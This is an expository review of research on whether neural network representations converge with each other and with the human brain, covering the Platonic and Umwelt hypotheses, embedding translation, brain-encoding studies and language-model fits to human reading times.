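Researchers also dispute whether the shared structure is local. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) noticed that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that uses them. You, Jang and colleagues added a global measure that ignores distances, based on the *minimum spanning tree*, which is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items, directly or through others.

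In the five-item example, both trees link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car, and car to bus. The tree score is therefore a perfect 1, although the horse has different neighbours in the two models. On the 204 real pairs, calibrated tree scores rose with model size much as neighbour scores did, and the two scores were correlated at 0.968.

You and colleagues take this as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but nearest-neighbour links may explain the high correlation. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models share. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1. There were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not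 establish that their number increases with model size.

The results on distance from You and colleagues are more useful. The team put the two models' distances on a common scale, then gave a shared neighbour less credit the more its distance differed between the models.

| Credit lost for a 10 per cent difference in distance | Share of the neighbour score that remained |
|---|---|
| 9 per cent | 85.6 per cent |
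| 61 per cent | 39.2 per cent |
| Almost all | 5.8 per cent |

Stricter rules necessarily lower the score, so the lower scores alone prove little. But scores also rose less with model size under stricter rules. As models get larger, their agreement on neighbours evidently grows faster than their agreement on distances.

To explain this pattern, Bangachev and colleagues propose that each item has a small set of attributes and that a model's embedding is roughly a weighted sum of one direction for each attribute. Different models may represent the same attributes but give them different weights. For example, a horse has legs and fur like a dog, and carries passengers like a bus. Two models that weight these attributes differently will differ on all three distances between these items, but the dog and the bus will be near the horse in both models as long as the weights are similar enough. If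 the weights differ too much, the horse will have different neighbours in the two models, as in the five-item example.

To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from vision, language and mixed models, and treated the resulting features as estimates of the attributes. Models usually shared more neighbours when compared on these features than on their original embeddings, especially when one model worked with images and the other with text. Part of this increase may come from filtering, since the researchers discarded features that were active for very many or very few items. The autoencoders also may not find the attributes a person would name.

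They also found that language models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement is roughly proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency, so it is about half as large for a word four times as common. Sampling error shrinks in the same way as a sample grows. Some of the difference between models therefore looks like ordinary noise that more data would reduce, as the Platonic hypothesis requires. But these models all learned from text, so the result is little evidence of whether more data would make vision and language models converge.

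### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

Models of the same kind can have representations similar enough to translate between. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with text-embedding models, which turn each passage into one vector so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. They had a million vectors from each of two models, with no passage common to both sets.

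Jha and colleagues trained their program, vec2vec, to translate vectors from one model's space into another's while meeting several requirements. Translated vectors had to be hard for a second network to distinguish from real ones. A vector translated into the other model's space and back had to return to its starting point. Passages whose vectors were close before translation had to stay close afterwards. When the researchers removed any one of these requirements, the translator failed.

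They tested each translation by checking whether the right vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates, or of 800 for tweets.

| Translation | Questions and Wikipedia text | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to GTR | 91% | 95% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stella and GTE, in the last row, are both built on the language model BERT, and their vectors for the Wikipedia text match perfectly without translation, so their similarity is not evidence of convergence. The other pairs are built on different base models, and without translation their vectors match no better than chance. For these pairs, the shapes of the two clouds of vectors were enough to work out which parts corresponded, much as Kawakita and colleagues matched colours without labels.

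Training the translator was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Accuracy was often poor on medical records, which contain many words absent from the translator's training data. For translation into the text embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on images as well as captions, accuracy ranged from 0 to 35 per cent. The translated vectors still contain enough information to be a security risk. For some pairs of models, another program used these vectors alone to recover some of the content of up to 80 per cent of a set of company emails.

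Jha and colleagues claim that researchers can find the shared structure without paired examples, which is why they call their version the *strong* Platonic representation hypothesis. But it is narrower than the original in that it covers only networks with the same objective and the same kind of input. All the models learned to embed human text for similar purposes, so their similarity is to be expected from shared constraints, whether or not a single best representation exists.

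### A rival explanation

Bosch and colleagues start from that last possibility. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world it can sense and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet markings on flowers that people can't see, and excludes red. Under the Umwelt representation hypothesis, a system's representations depend on constraints such as its senses, surroundings, goals and resources, and two systems' representations are alike only as far as these constraints overlap. A network's Umwelt consists of its data, design and training goal.

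The networks in most studies have very similar training data, objectives and designs. People took the training photographs, mostly in places where people live, and named the categories. Training without labels usually aims at representations that suit tasks people care about. Common network designs also borrow ideas from human vision, such as processing an image in successive stages. Bosch and colleagues conclude that researchers have found one cluster of similar systems that includes humans and have mistaken it for a universal endpoint. Huh and colleagues partly concede this, noting that researchers often try to make systems reason as people do, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

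The two hypotheses also disagree about how to interpret differences between systems. Huh and colleagues borrow the opening of *Anna Karenina*, which says that happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. If strong models are like happy families, the remaining differences between them should be errors. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. For example, the mantis shrimp has sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in humans, and some moths have visual neurons that work as a star compass. Learning to read also produces a specialised brain region that people are not born with.

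Animals are weak evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns what happens as capacity, data and the number of tasks grow, and a moth has little of any of these. Bosch and colleagues believe that a bee with a larger brain and more data still wouldn't acquire human representations, but nobody can run that experiment. Koepke and colleagues found stronger evidence. Six language models, given only captions, ordered the images within a category almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Vision networks also closely matched one another. If the gap between language and vision models were noise, the models of each kind would not match so closely on the details that distinguish them from the other kind.

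The Umwelt hypothesis is hard to test because any two systems share some constraints and differ in others, so a supporter can attribute every similarity to the shared constraints and every difference to the rest. Researchers can derive a prediction from it only if they say in advance which constraints matter and how much. Bosch and colleagues don't rule out universal representations. They suggest that sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation could all represent a solid obstacle.

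### Training on data from outside human life

To separate the two hypotheses, researchers could train networks on data that people neither made nor chose to suit their own senses. Echolocation is a good candidate. Researchers could fly a recorder through a forest, collecting the echoes of bat-like calls and taking a photograph at every point. They could then train one network on the echoes and another on the photographs, and compare them as Huh and colleagues compared images with captions.

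Both hypotheses predict some agreement about trunks and open spaces, and none about colour, which echoes do not carry. Huh and colleagues say that representations of two kinds of data can align only as far as the data share information. The predictions differ for things that both kinds of data record, such as the shape and texture of leaves. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the two networks will represent these features more similarly as they grow and take on more tasks. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that a gap will remain and that it will depend on the task. For example, echo networks trained to find moths would differ from the vision network in different ways from those trained to avoid branches. Each difference should also recur when researchers retrain the networks from new random starting weights.

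Nobody seems to have published such a test. Bosch and colleagues list echolocation and smell among the kinds of data that researchers have hardly explored. The closest existing work is *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), which compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took chemical formulas written as strings of characters as input, others the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others protein sequences. Their representations were significantly aligned despite the different inputs, tasks and designs.

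This counts in favour of the Platonic hypothesis, because no photographer or novelist chose how the atoms were arranged. But statistical significance shows only that the agreement exceeded chance. The models also shared a subject, and chemists had devised the notation and chosen which substances to include. The Umwelt hypothesis would also predict that systems modelling matter form a cluster. A harder test of the Platonic hypothesis would be whether the representations in that cluster become more similar to those of vision and language models as all the models grow.

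Astronomers have run the converse test, using non-human data to compare models instead of to train them. *The Platonic Universe* (Smith, Souray and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models, most of them general-purpose and some specific to astronomy, on galaxies without any further training. Larger models carried more information about the galaxies' physical properties. Models that carried more of this information also shared more neighbours, but global similarity did not follow the same pattern, just as Gröger and colleagues found for captions. The result held even between images of galaxies and their spectra, which record brightness at each wavelength.

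Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, drew a practical prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If each model gives a noisy view of one underlying structure, combining the views should cancel some of the noise. They joined the embeddings of 22 models, compressed the result, and used it to estimate the properties and shapes of galaxies. The combination outperformed every individual model on 19 of 21 measures, and it improved as the models became more varied in design. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts much the same, however, since models that represent different aspects of a galaxy would also do better together. One could distinguish the two hypotheses by checking whether the models' errors are independent or whether each model family reliably captures something that the others miss.

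An example from astronomy suggests that a network's training data can narrowly limit what it can represent. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) left out one major sky survey's spectra because a network trained on another survey's spectra could not represent them meaningfully, even though both instruments had recorded light from the same sky and researchers had matched the wavelengths.

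## Language models compared with recordings of the human brain

Language allows a more direct comparison than most of the cases so far, because researchers can give a person and a language model the same story and compare the activity it produces in each. A model's activations often predict the brain recordings. Some neuroscientists conclude that brains and models process language in similar ways. Others think the predictions work because of something simpler, such as the meanings of individual words.

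### From a story to a score

*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) reports a typical encoding experiment. Five people listened to about five hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The scanner took an image every two seconds, for a total of 9,189 images per person. Each image divided the brain into cubes 2.6 millimetres wide, called voxels, and the researchers analysed about 90,000 of them in each person's cortex.

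They then gave a transcript of the stories to a language model and saved its activations at every word. One layer of GPT-2 Small produces 768 numbers per word. People say several words in the two seconds between images, so the researchers interpolated between words to get one list of 768 numbers for each image. Because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity by several seconds, they matched each image with the activations from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier, or 3,072 numbers per image.

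The next step was to find, for each voxel, the weights *w*ᵢ that minimise

Σₜ [*y*(*t*) − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(*t*)]² + *α* Σᵢ *w*ᵢ².

Here *y*(*t*) is the voxel's activity in image *t*, and *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the *i*th of the 3,072 numbers. The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and *α* sets how strongly. Without the penalty, a regression with 3,072 weights and only 9,189 images would fit much of the noise.

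Finally, Antonello and Huth kept the weights fixed and predicted each voxel's activity during a new story. Each person had heard this story five times, and averaging the five recordings reduced the noise. A voxel's score is the correlation between its predicted and recorded activity. They averaged the scores over the voxels that responded consistently to the story, and then over the five people.

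A high score means the model's activations carry information about whatever drives activity in those voxels. As with image classifiers, the score doesn't fall if the model also has features the brain lacks.

### Predicting the next word

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better. As Antonello and Huth describe the argument, this correlation suggested that next-word prediction is fundamental to how people process language. If so, the brain and the model would share a task as well as data, and would naturally form similar representations.

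Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. They first asked 50 people to guess every word of a 30-minute podcast from the words before it. People were right 28 per cent of the time on average, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6 per cent of the time. How predictable each word was for people correlated at 0.79 with how predictable it was for GPT-2.

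Nine other people, who had epilepsy and electrodes on the surface of their brains, listened to the podcast. The electrodes recorded activity millisecond by millisecond, so the researchers could examine the moments before each word began. Activity up to 800 milliseconds before a word carried information about which word was coming. Some of that information could have come from the previous words, since someone who has just heard "deep in the" is already thinking about places. But the effect remained when Goldstein and colleagues replaced the word vectors with random ones, which removes any similarity between related words, and when they excluded pairs of words that recurred in the story.

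Their most convincing test used words that GPT-2 guessed wrongly. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, GPT-2 predicted "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". Brain activity carried information about the wrong guess before such a word began, and about the word people actually heard afterwards. About 400 milliseconds after the start of a word, activity was higher if the word was surprising.

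This is better evidence of prediction than a correlation across models, but GPT-2 predicts "ocean" from the preceding words, so its guess also summarizes the context. A brain that tracked the context for some other purpose could produce part of the same result. Goldstein and colleagues also say that the internal mechanisms of brains and models differ, and claim only that the two share three principles: predicting the next word, registering how unexpected it is, and representing words in context.

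In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose sentences that would drive or suppress activity in people's language areas. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, describe this as causal evidence of shared representational structure. The experiment shows that a model can help to control brain activity as well as predict it. But the sentences could have worked through any property that the model encodes and the language areas respond to, even one as simple as how odd a sentence is. Testing language models with similar encoding scores against each other, as was done with two vision networks, would show which of their features matter.

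### Features that suit many tasks

Antonello and Huth doubt that next-word prediction explains the scores. They repeated their experiment with 97 representations from many kinds of language system, including GPT-2, BERT, programs that label parts of speech, and translation models. For each one, they also measured how well it predicted the next word and how well it predicted the other representations, an ability they called general transfer. To keep large representations from scoring higher just because of their size, they compressed each one to 20 numbers before measuring transfer.

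| What the representation is good at predicting | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.847 |
| Other language representations in general | 0.864 |
| A representation from an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

The first correlation confirms the earlier finding. The second is about as high, so features useful for many language tasks explain the brain scores just as well. The third comparison is deliberately absurd. If the first correlation showed that the brain predicts, the third would show that the listeners' brains were translating the stories into German, a language none of them spoke fluently.

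A second test compared layers within GPT-2. Later layers predict the next word better, so they should also match the brain better if the brain is predicting words. Instead, scores peaked between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the network and then fell steeply. The last layer could still have matched a few areas that specialise in prediction, so Antonello and Huth calculated what it added to the best layer, which in GPT-2 Small was the ninth of twelve:

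variance unique to layer 12 = *R*²(layers 9 and 12 together) − *R*²(layer 9 alone).

If the two layers together explained 10 per cent of a voxel's variance and layer 9 alone explained 8 per cent, layer 12 would add 2 percentage points. In the actual data, layer 12 added nothing significant to layer 9 anywhere in the cortex.

Someone who thinks the brain predicts language could reply that the last layer must predict a specific word, while the brain may predict something more abstract, such as the topic or general meaning. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but too vague to test until its supporters say which measurements would count against it. They also accept that fMRI may be too slow to detect prediction, and that the brain may predict words even if encoding scores are poor evidence that it does.

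Their objection weakens one explanation of convergence more than it weakens the case for convergence in general. If many language tasks lead to the same useful features, a brain and a model could both develop them without sharing any particular task. The shared constraint would then be the structure of language. This resembles the first of the three pressures behind the Platonic hypothesis, in which each additional task leaves fewer suitable representations. However, features can also be widely useful because they are simple. For example, almost any language task requires some information about what the words mean.

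### Word meanings and word order

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction against another possible explanation, compression. The study used a multilingual version of BERT and brain recordings from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French.

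The study measured prediction by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word, which researchers also use to predict reading times. It measured compression by intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a representation varies. If either explained the match with the brain, it should have risen or fallen with the brain scores from layer to layer. Surprisal decreased through the network and dropped sharply at the last layer, while dimensionality peaked at the tenth of the twelve layers. Neither pattern matched the brain scores. This doesn't rule out prediction or compression in either system, but neither measure explains why some layers match the brain better than others.

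Yang and colleagues also tested FastText's fixed word vectors, which scored at least as well as the multilingual BERT in all three languages. This seriously weakens the case that high scores show a model and a brain understand sentences in the same way. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their average FastText vectors are identical. An fMRI image that covers two seconds of speech can easily include either sentence in full, and a model that does not represent who bit whom could still predict the image well.

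*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reaches a similar conclusion for fMRI recordings from the brain's language areas. Word meanings are also easy for a model to learn, because they are much of what its training text conveys. If they account for most of a brain score, the score is weak evidence that the model developed human-like ways of combining words.

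Context does help somewhat in explaining brain activity. Yang and colleagues compared BERT's last layer with the fixed vectors that the same network starts from. The last layer did better, and in 46 of 416 brain regions it explained variance that the fixed vectors did not. The fixed vectors explained no additional variance in any region. This is a fairer test of context than comparing BERT with FastText, because those two models differ in many other ways. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may have little chance to benefit from context in *The Little Prince*, because its grammar is simple and its plot is mostly linear.

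In Goldstein and colleagues' recordings, the benefit of context was clearer. GPT-2's activations predicted activity at 71 left-hemisphere electrodes where fixed vectors did not. When the researchers averaged GPT-2's activations over every occurrence of a word, so that "monkey" had the same vector throughout the podcast, the prediction score fell to the level of the fixed vectors. This study and the *Little Prince* study used different stories, models and recording methods, any of which could explain why context mattered more here.

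*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* compared 19 models with recordings of six people who had read 243 sentences. When the researcher, Iñigo Parra, removed the signals that tell a transformer where each word stands, brain scores fell by up to 0.4. This seems to suggest that word order matters a great deal, but removing signals that the models had relied on throughout training probably disrupts much more than word order. Models trained without position signals from the start would provide a better test. The study's comparison with transformers trained on proteins has a similar limit. Their match with the brain disappeared, so training on just any sequences is not enough, but nothing in that training would lead a network to represent even the meaning of an English word.

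Some scores also depend on the timing of the recording, as Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues showed with their dummy model. Yang and colleagues avoided this by holding out a whole ten-minute run of the recording each time, while Antonello and Huth tested on separate stories.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model's layers correspond to successive stages of processing in the brain. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the order of the layers corresponds to the timing of brain responses, but Yang and colleagues found no consistent progression from early layers in sensory areas to late layers in higher areas. They accept that electrodes can detect rapid changes that fMRI misses, so brain responses could follow the order of the layers over time even if that order doesn't appear in the spatial layout of the cortex.

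### Better models, judged on pictures

The largest comparison is *Alignment between Brains and AI*, in which Guobin Shen and colleagues claimed compelling evidence for convergent evolution. They compared 630 models with fMRI recordings and found that models that performed better were more similar to the brain. The correlation between performance and brain similarity was 0.89 for the 36 language models and 0.53 for the 594 vision models.

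The brain recordings came from four people looking at photographs. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received a written caption for each one, which the four people neither read nor heard. The figure of 0.89 therefore means that better language models arrange captions more like the brain arranges the photographs those captions describe. This resembles the matches between captions and vision networks, but it isn't evidence about how people process sentences. The version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 states this limit in its abstract.

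Shen and colleagues originally took the difference between 0.89 and 0.53 as a sign that language constrains solutions more tightly than vision does, but the two groups of models are too different for that comparison. The 36 language models came from a few families and ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the two groups were scored on different performance tests. A correlation can be high simply because a group includes both very weak and very strong models.

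Shen and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, so part of the trend could also come from the greater width of larger models, the problem that Gröger and colleagues corrected for. This effect would be small if each comparison used many more pictures than the network has units.

*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* supports the trend with actual language. However, *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) found that models predict brain responses even when trained on only about as much language as a child is exposed to. This weakens the objection that any similarity between models and people must be superficial because they learn from such different quantities of language.

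Shen and colleagues also followed the Pythia family of language models through training. Similarity to the brain levelled off after about 10 per cent of the training text, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their final values. They suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards good performance. For the ICML version they added Granger tests to check whether one quantity's past values improve predictions of a second quantity beyond what the second's own past values allow. Past similarity predicted later performance more reliably than the reverse.

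Brain similarity doesn't necessarily cause better test performance just because it appears first. A model could learn common word meanings early and need them both to match the brain and to pass the tests later. Tests marked right or wrong can also hide early progress, because the model gets credit only once it ranks the correct answer above every alternative. In the middle layers, similarity declined somewhat after its early peak while performance kept improving. The ICML version uses the more cautious phrase "early-emerging correlate of learning".

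### Changing the language of the training text

The researchers did not deliberately change a constraint in any of these comparisons. Guo and colleagues came closer by comparing two models of the same design and size trained mainly on different languages. About 90 per cent of LLaMA-2-7B's training text was English, while about 55 per cent of Baichuan2-7B's was Chinese. Guo and colleagues tested both models, along with five others, on the *Little Prince* recordings.

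The table gives three of the models' scores as fractions of the noise ceiling.

| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (mainly English) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B (mainly Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R (many languages) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Each of the first two models matched speakers of its own main language best. Earlier studies had mostly compared English-trained models with English speakers, so they could not have shown this pattern. The multilingual model matched all three groups about equally well.

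The Chinese listeners' brain activity matched Baichuan2 better than LLaMA-2, while the English listeners' matched LLaMA-2 better. Researchers had scanned the three groups at different institutions, and differences between the scanners could affect comparisons between languages. Those differences can't explain this reversal, because both models were compared with the same recordings. However, the two models may differ in other ways, such as the quality of their training text, and a single matched pair cannot rule that out.

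Having only three languages is a bigger problem for the study's other main conclusion, that similarity also falls as a language's grammar differs more from that of the model's main language. Guo and colleagues measured grammatical distance by the share of features on which two languages differ: 21 per cent for English and French, and 48 per cent for English and Chinese. The decline was 2.3 times as steep in a frontal region associated with syntax as in a temporal region associated with word meaning. But the researchers fitted each slope to three points, and they say the pattern needs confirmation in at least ten languages.

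The reversal between LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 shows that training data affect the match, which both convergence and inheritance predict. The reversal may also have occurred simply because a model trained on little Chinese represents many Chinese words poorly, so its activations predict very little about a Chinese listener's brain activity. Models that were worse at predicting text in a language also tended to match its speakers' brain activity less well (a correlation of −0.62), which is consistent with this explanation. A more informative comparison would use two models that predict Chinese equally well but were trained on different mixtures of languages.

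Raw scores also vary widely with the method of analysis. Guo and colleagues report an average score of 0.172 for multilingual BERT and English listeners. Yang and colleagues used the same model and set of recordings, but their average score did not exceed 0.038 in any of the brain's large networks. Guo and colleagues concentrated on language areas, while Yang and colleagues covered the whole brain and gave the model only one sentence of context at a time.

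### A reanalysis in which nothing passed

The most negative result comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, which applied a set of tests called L-PACT to existing recordings. To pass, a model had to meet four main requirements:

1. It had to predict new brain data better than simple features such as timing, and better than the strongest of several controls. These included random numbers and the model's own activations shifted in time.
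2. Its relations to different recording sites had to resemble the sites' relations to one another.
3. Removing one kind of information from the model, such as surprisal, had to harm predictions of the matching brain signals more than predictions of others.
4. Its score had to come close to the level at which brain recordings predict each other.

None of the 146 cases passed any of these tests. Jia concludes that the controls explain the apparent similarity in these data, and that prediction scores alone do not show that a model is organised like a brain.

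The other studies support the second conclusion well. But the reanalysis is of little use for explaining the positive scores those studies reported, because most of its comparisons had hardly any similarity to explain. Only 35 of 414 prediction scores were above zero, even before any correction for controls. If a model can't predict a set of recordings at all, we can't use controls on those recordings to learn why models predict other recordings successfully.

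The evidence is also narrow. Of the 146 cases, 134 came from one dataset recorded with MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. All six models were small, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. Jia acknowledges both limits.

Jia planted an artificial signal in simulated data to check that the tests could detect real similarity, and the signal passed all four. The analysis also detected responses to the start of words and the loudness of speech. In one dataset, brain activity from one run of the experiment, used in place of the model, passed the second test when compared with another run. In a second dataset, one listener's brain activity could not substitute for another's on any of nine measures, so a language model was unlikely to succeed there.

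Requiring a model to meet every condition also makes a false negative more likely. L-PACT has six conditions: four tests, a check against controls and a check for replication. If a truly brain-like model had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all six only 26 per cent of the time. At that rate, though, 146 independent cases would still produce about 38 passes. The weak raw scores explain the complete absence of passes better than the strictness of the rule does.

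### Training a model away from the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to match the brain less and tested whether this harmed them. If their similarity to the brain came only from timing or other accidents, removing it should do no harm. The study used BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, and fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

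Merlin and Toneva attached two extra parts to each model. One predicted words in the text, to preserve the model's ability to do so. The other learned to predict brain activity from the model's activations. Training would normally adjust the model to make both predictions easier. The researchers reversed the sign of the correction that came from the brain predictor, so each step made brain activity harder to predict.

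This kind of training could damage a model regardless of what it removed. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained control models in the same way but shuffled the brain images so that they no longer matched the text. They trained linear probes on each model's activations to detect properties of language in more than 200 datasets, which covered grammar, meaning, word structure, discourse and reasoning.

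The models trained away from the brain did worse than the controls overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it fell just short of significance with *Harry Potter* (*p* = 0.055). GPT-2's results were inconsistent for the *Moth* stories, where the training had removed less of the similarity to the brain. Models trained towards the brain did better than the controls in every setting, but in some settings the original models, without this extra training, did better still.

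This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. It also shows that the features that predict brain activity include information about language. Timing alone could not produce that result, since removing timing information should not make nouns harder to tell from verbs.

The experiment doesn't establish that the lost information was specific to brains. Brain activity during reading depends on the meaning and structure of the text, so training a model to hide anything that predicts that activity will remove some of both. The control model had nothing comparable to hide because its images were shuffled. Antonello and Huth's German comparison suggests a better control, training a model to hide whatever predicts the activations of an English-to-German translator. If that did as much harm, the damage would come from losing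 generally useful features, whether or not the brain has them.

The result also casts doubt on the idea that predicting text inevitably leads to brain-like representations. Merlin and Toneva included only cases in which the altered model predicted held-out text about as well as its control. These altered models were much less similar to the brain, at least in the last layer, where the researchers measured similarity. The held-out text came from the same chapter or stories as the training passages, so the altered models may have become worse at predicting other text. If they matched their controls on a wide range of text, next-word prediction would be too easy, in the sense of the contravariance principle, to force a model of that size towards the brain's solution.

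## Human limits that language models do not share

If shared constraints make brains and language models alike, a constraint that only one of them faces should make them differ. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of the character of human intelligence comes from limits on time, computation and communication.

A human life lasts well under a million hours, and people have to learn some things, such as what a tiger looks like, from very few examples. Learning from so little data requires strong inductive biases, meaning anything besides the data that steers a learner towards a conclusion. Each person also has only one brain of fixed capacity, so people divide hard problems into smaller ones. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer by consulting an enormous table of shortest solutions. The fastest human solvers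 need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet because the methods use intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, people depend on language, teaching and institutions that outlive them.

The table compares these limits with those of a language model. The figures for words come from *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025).

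| Limit | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At most 100 million words by age 12 | 15 trillion words for Meta's Llama 3 |
| Computation | One brain, with a small working memory | More chips if needed, and direct access to as many as millions of earlier words |
| Communication | Speech, writing and teaching | Exact copying of whatever one model has learned |

Griffiths calculated that someone speaking 150 words a minute nonstop would need over 5,000 years to recite the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020. At that rate, Llama 3's training text would take about 190,000 years, and the child's 100 million words about 15 months. These numbers exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a model has to learn everything from its text, whereas people also have inductive biases from evolution, which Griffiths suggests thinking of as a kind of earlier training.

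The limit on human communication also affects models indirectly. Some researchers think that language builds sentences from reusable parts because people have so little time to pass on what they know. A model trained on text can learn both this structure and the use of subgoals without facing the limits that produced them. A limit that models do not share should therefore make them differ from people only where human text does not contain the solution.

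### Surprise and reading times

Reading is a good place to look for differences because text doesn't record how long anyone took to read it. Researchers predict reading times from surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that language-model surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages, and that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal across more than 2.2 million measurements in English.

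For years, models that were better at predicting the next word also gave a better fit to reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used data from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from simple features such as word length and position, then measured how much adding each model's surprisal improved the predictions. In every family, the improvement shrank with each increase in model size.

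The larger models underestimated how long people spend on names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", for example, a large model assigns "Presley" a very high probability. The largest model's average surprisal on these words was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest model's, so it gave them roughly four times the probability. For the larger models, the regression also predicted reading times that were too long for words such as "would", on which the models hardly differed. This happened because larger models give lower surprisals overall, so the regression had to assign more reading time to each bit.

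Oh and Schuler attribute this to knowledge that large models gain from far more text than anyone could read. In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), they report that most models fit human reading times best after about two billion training tokens and worse after that. That is still well over ten times what a child hears by age 12, which suggests that the quantity of text is not the only thing that matters. A network presumably learns less from each sentence than a person does, so it needs more text to reach a similar level of knowledge.

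Oh and Linzen argue that models' short-term memory matters as well. When a passage repeats, a model can assign the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them far less accurately. Readers also struggle with "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb, but large models treat the sentence as only mildly improbable. Oh and Linzen suspect that the models can keep several readings available at once.

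### Models that forget

If perfect memory causes the mismatch, a model that forgets should fit better. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, tested this with a method called ALiBi, which engineers had developed to help models handle long texts. A transformer normally scores each earlier word by how well it matches what the current word is looking for. ALiBi subtracts a penalty for distance:

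score = match − *m* × distance.

The model then exponentiates the scores to get weights, so the penalty multiplies a word's weight by *e*^(−*m* × distance). Each attention head has its own *m*. Before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, a word 20 tokens back has less than 1 per cent of the weight it would have without the penalty if *m* = 1/4, and 92 per cent if *m* = 1/256.

Adding this penalty to a finished model worsened its fit to reading times. But when Clark and colleagues trained a small model with the penalty from the start, it fitted six sets of English reading data significantly better than an ordinary model.

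In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) gave language models a forgetting curve based on studies of human memory. The models, trained on 10 or 100 million words, kept the last three to seven words perfectly and gradually lost older ones. They predicted text slightly better than models that had the same random start but did not forget, and they scored higher on a grammar test, by 1 percentage point with the smaller training set and 2.3 with the larger. Without the short period of perfect memory, forgetting made the models worse at predicting text.

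Yet the forgetful models fitted human reading times worse, whether those times were measured by key presses or by eye tracking. Neither of the usual explanations for a poor fit applies, because the models were trained on no more text than a child encounters and did not underestimate reading times for rare words as large models do.

Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Beyond Static and Linear*. They trained models of two sizes on three bodies of text, from 10 million to 2 billion tokens, with several kinds of memory limit. Some limits depended on distance, as in ALiBi or a window that covered only the last two, three or five tokens in each layer. Others depended on the words in between, because psychologists have evidence that similar words interfere with one another in memory. No limit significantly improved the fit in any of the six settings. A limit based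 on the intervening words ranked first in five of them, but the margins could be due to chance. The short windows made the fit significantly worse in all six.

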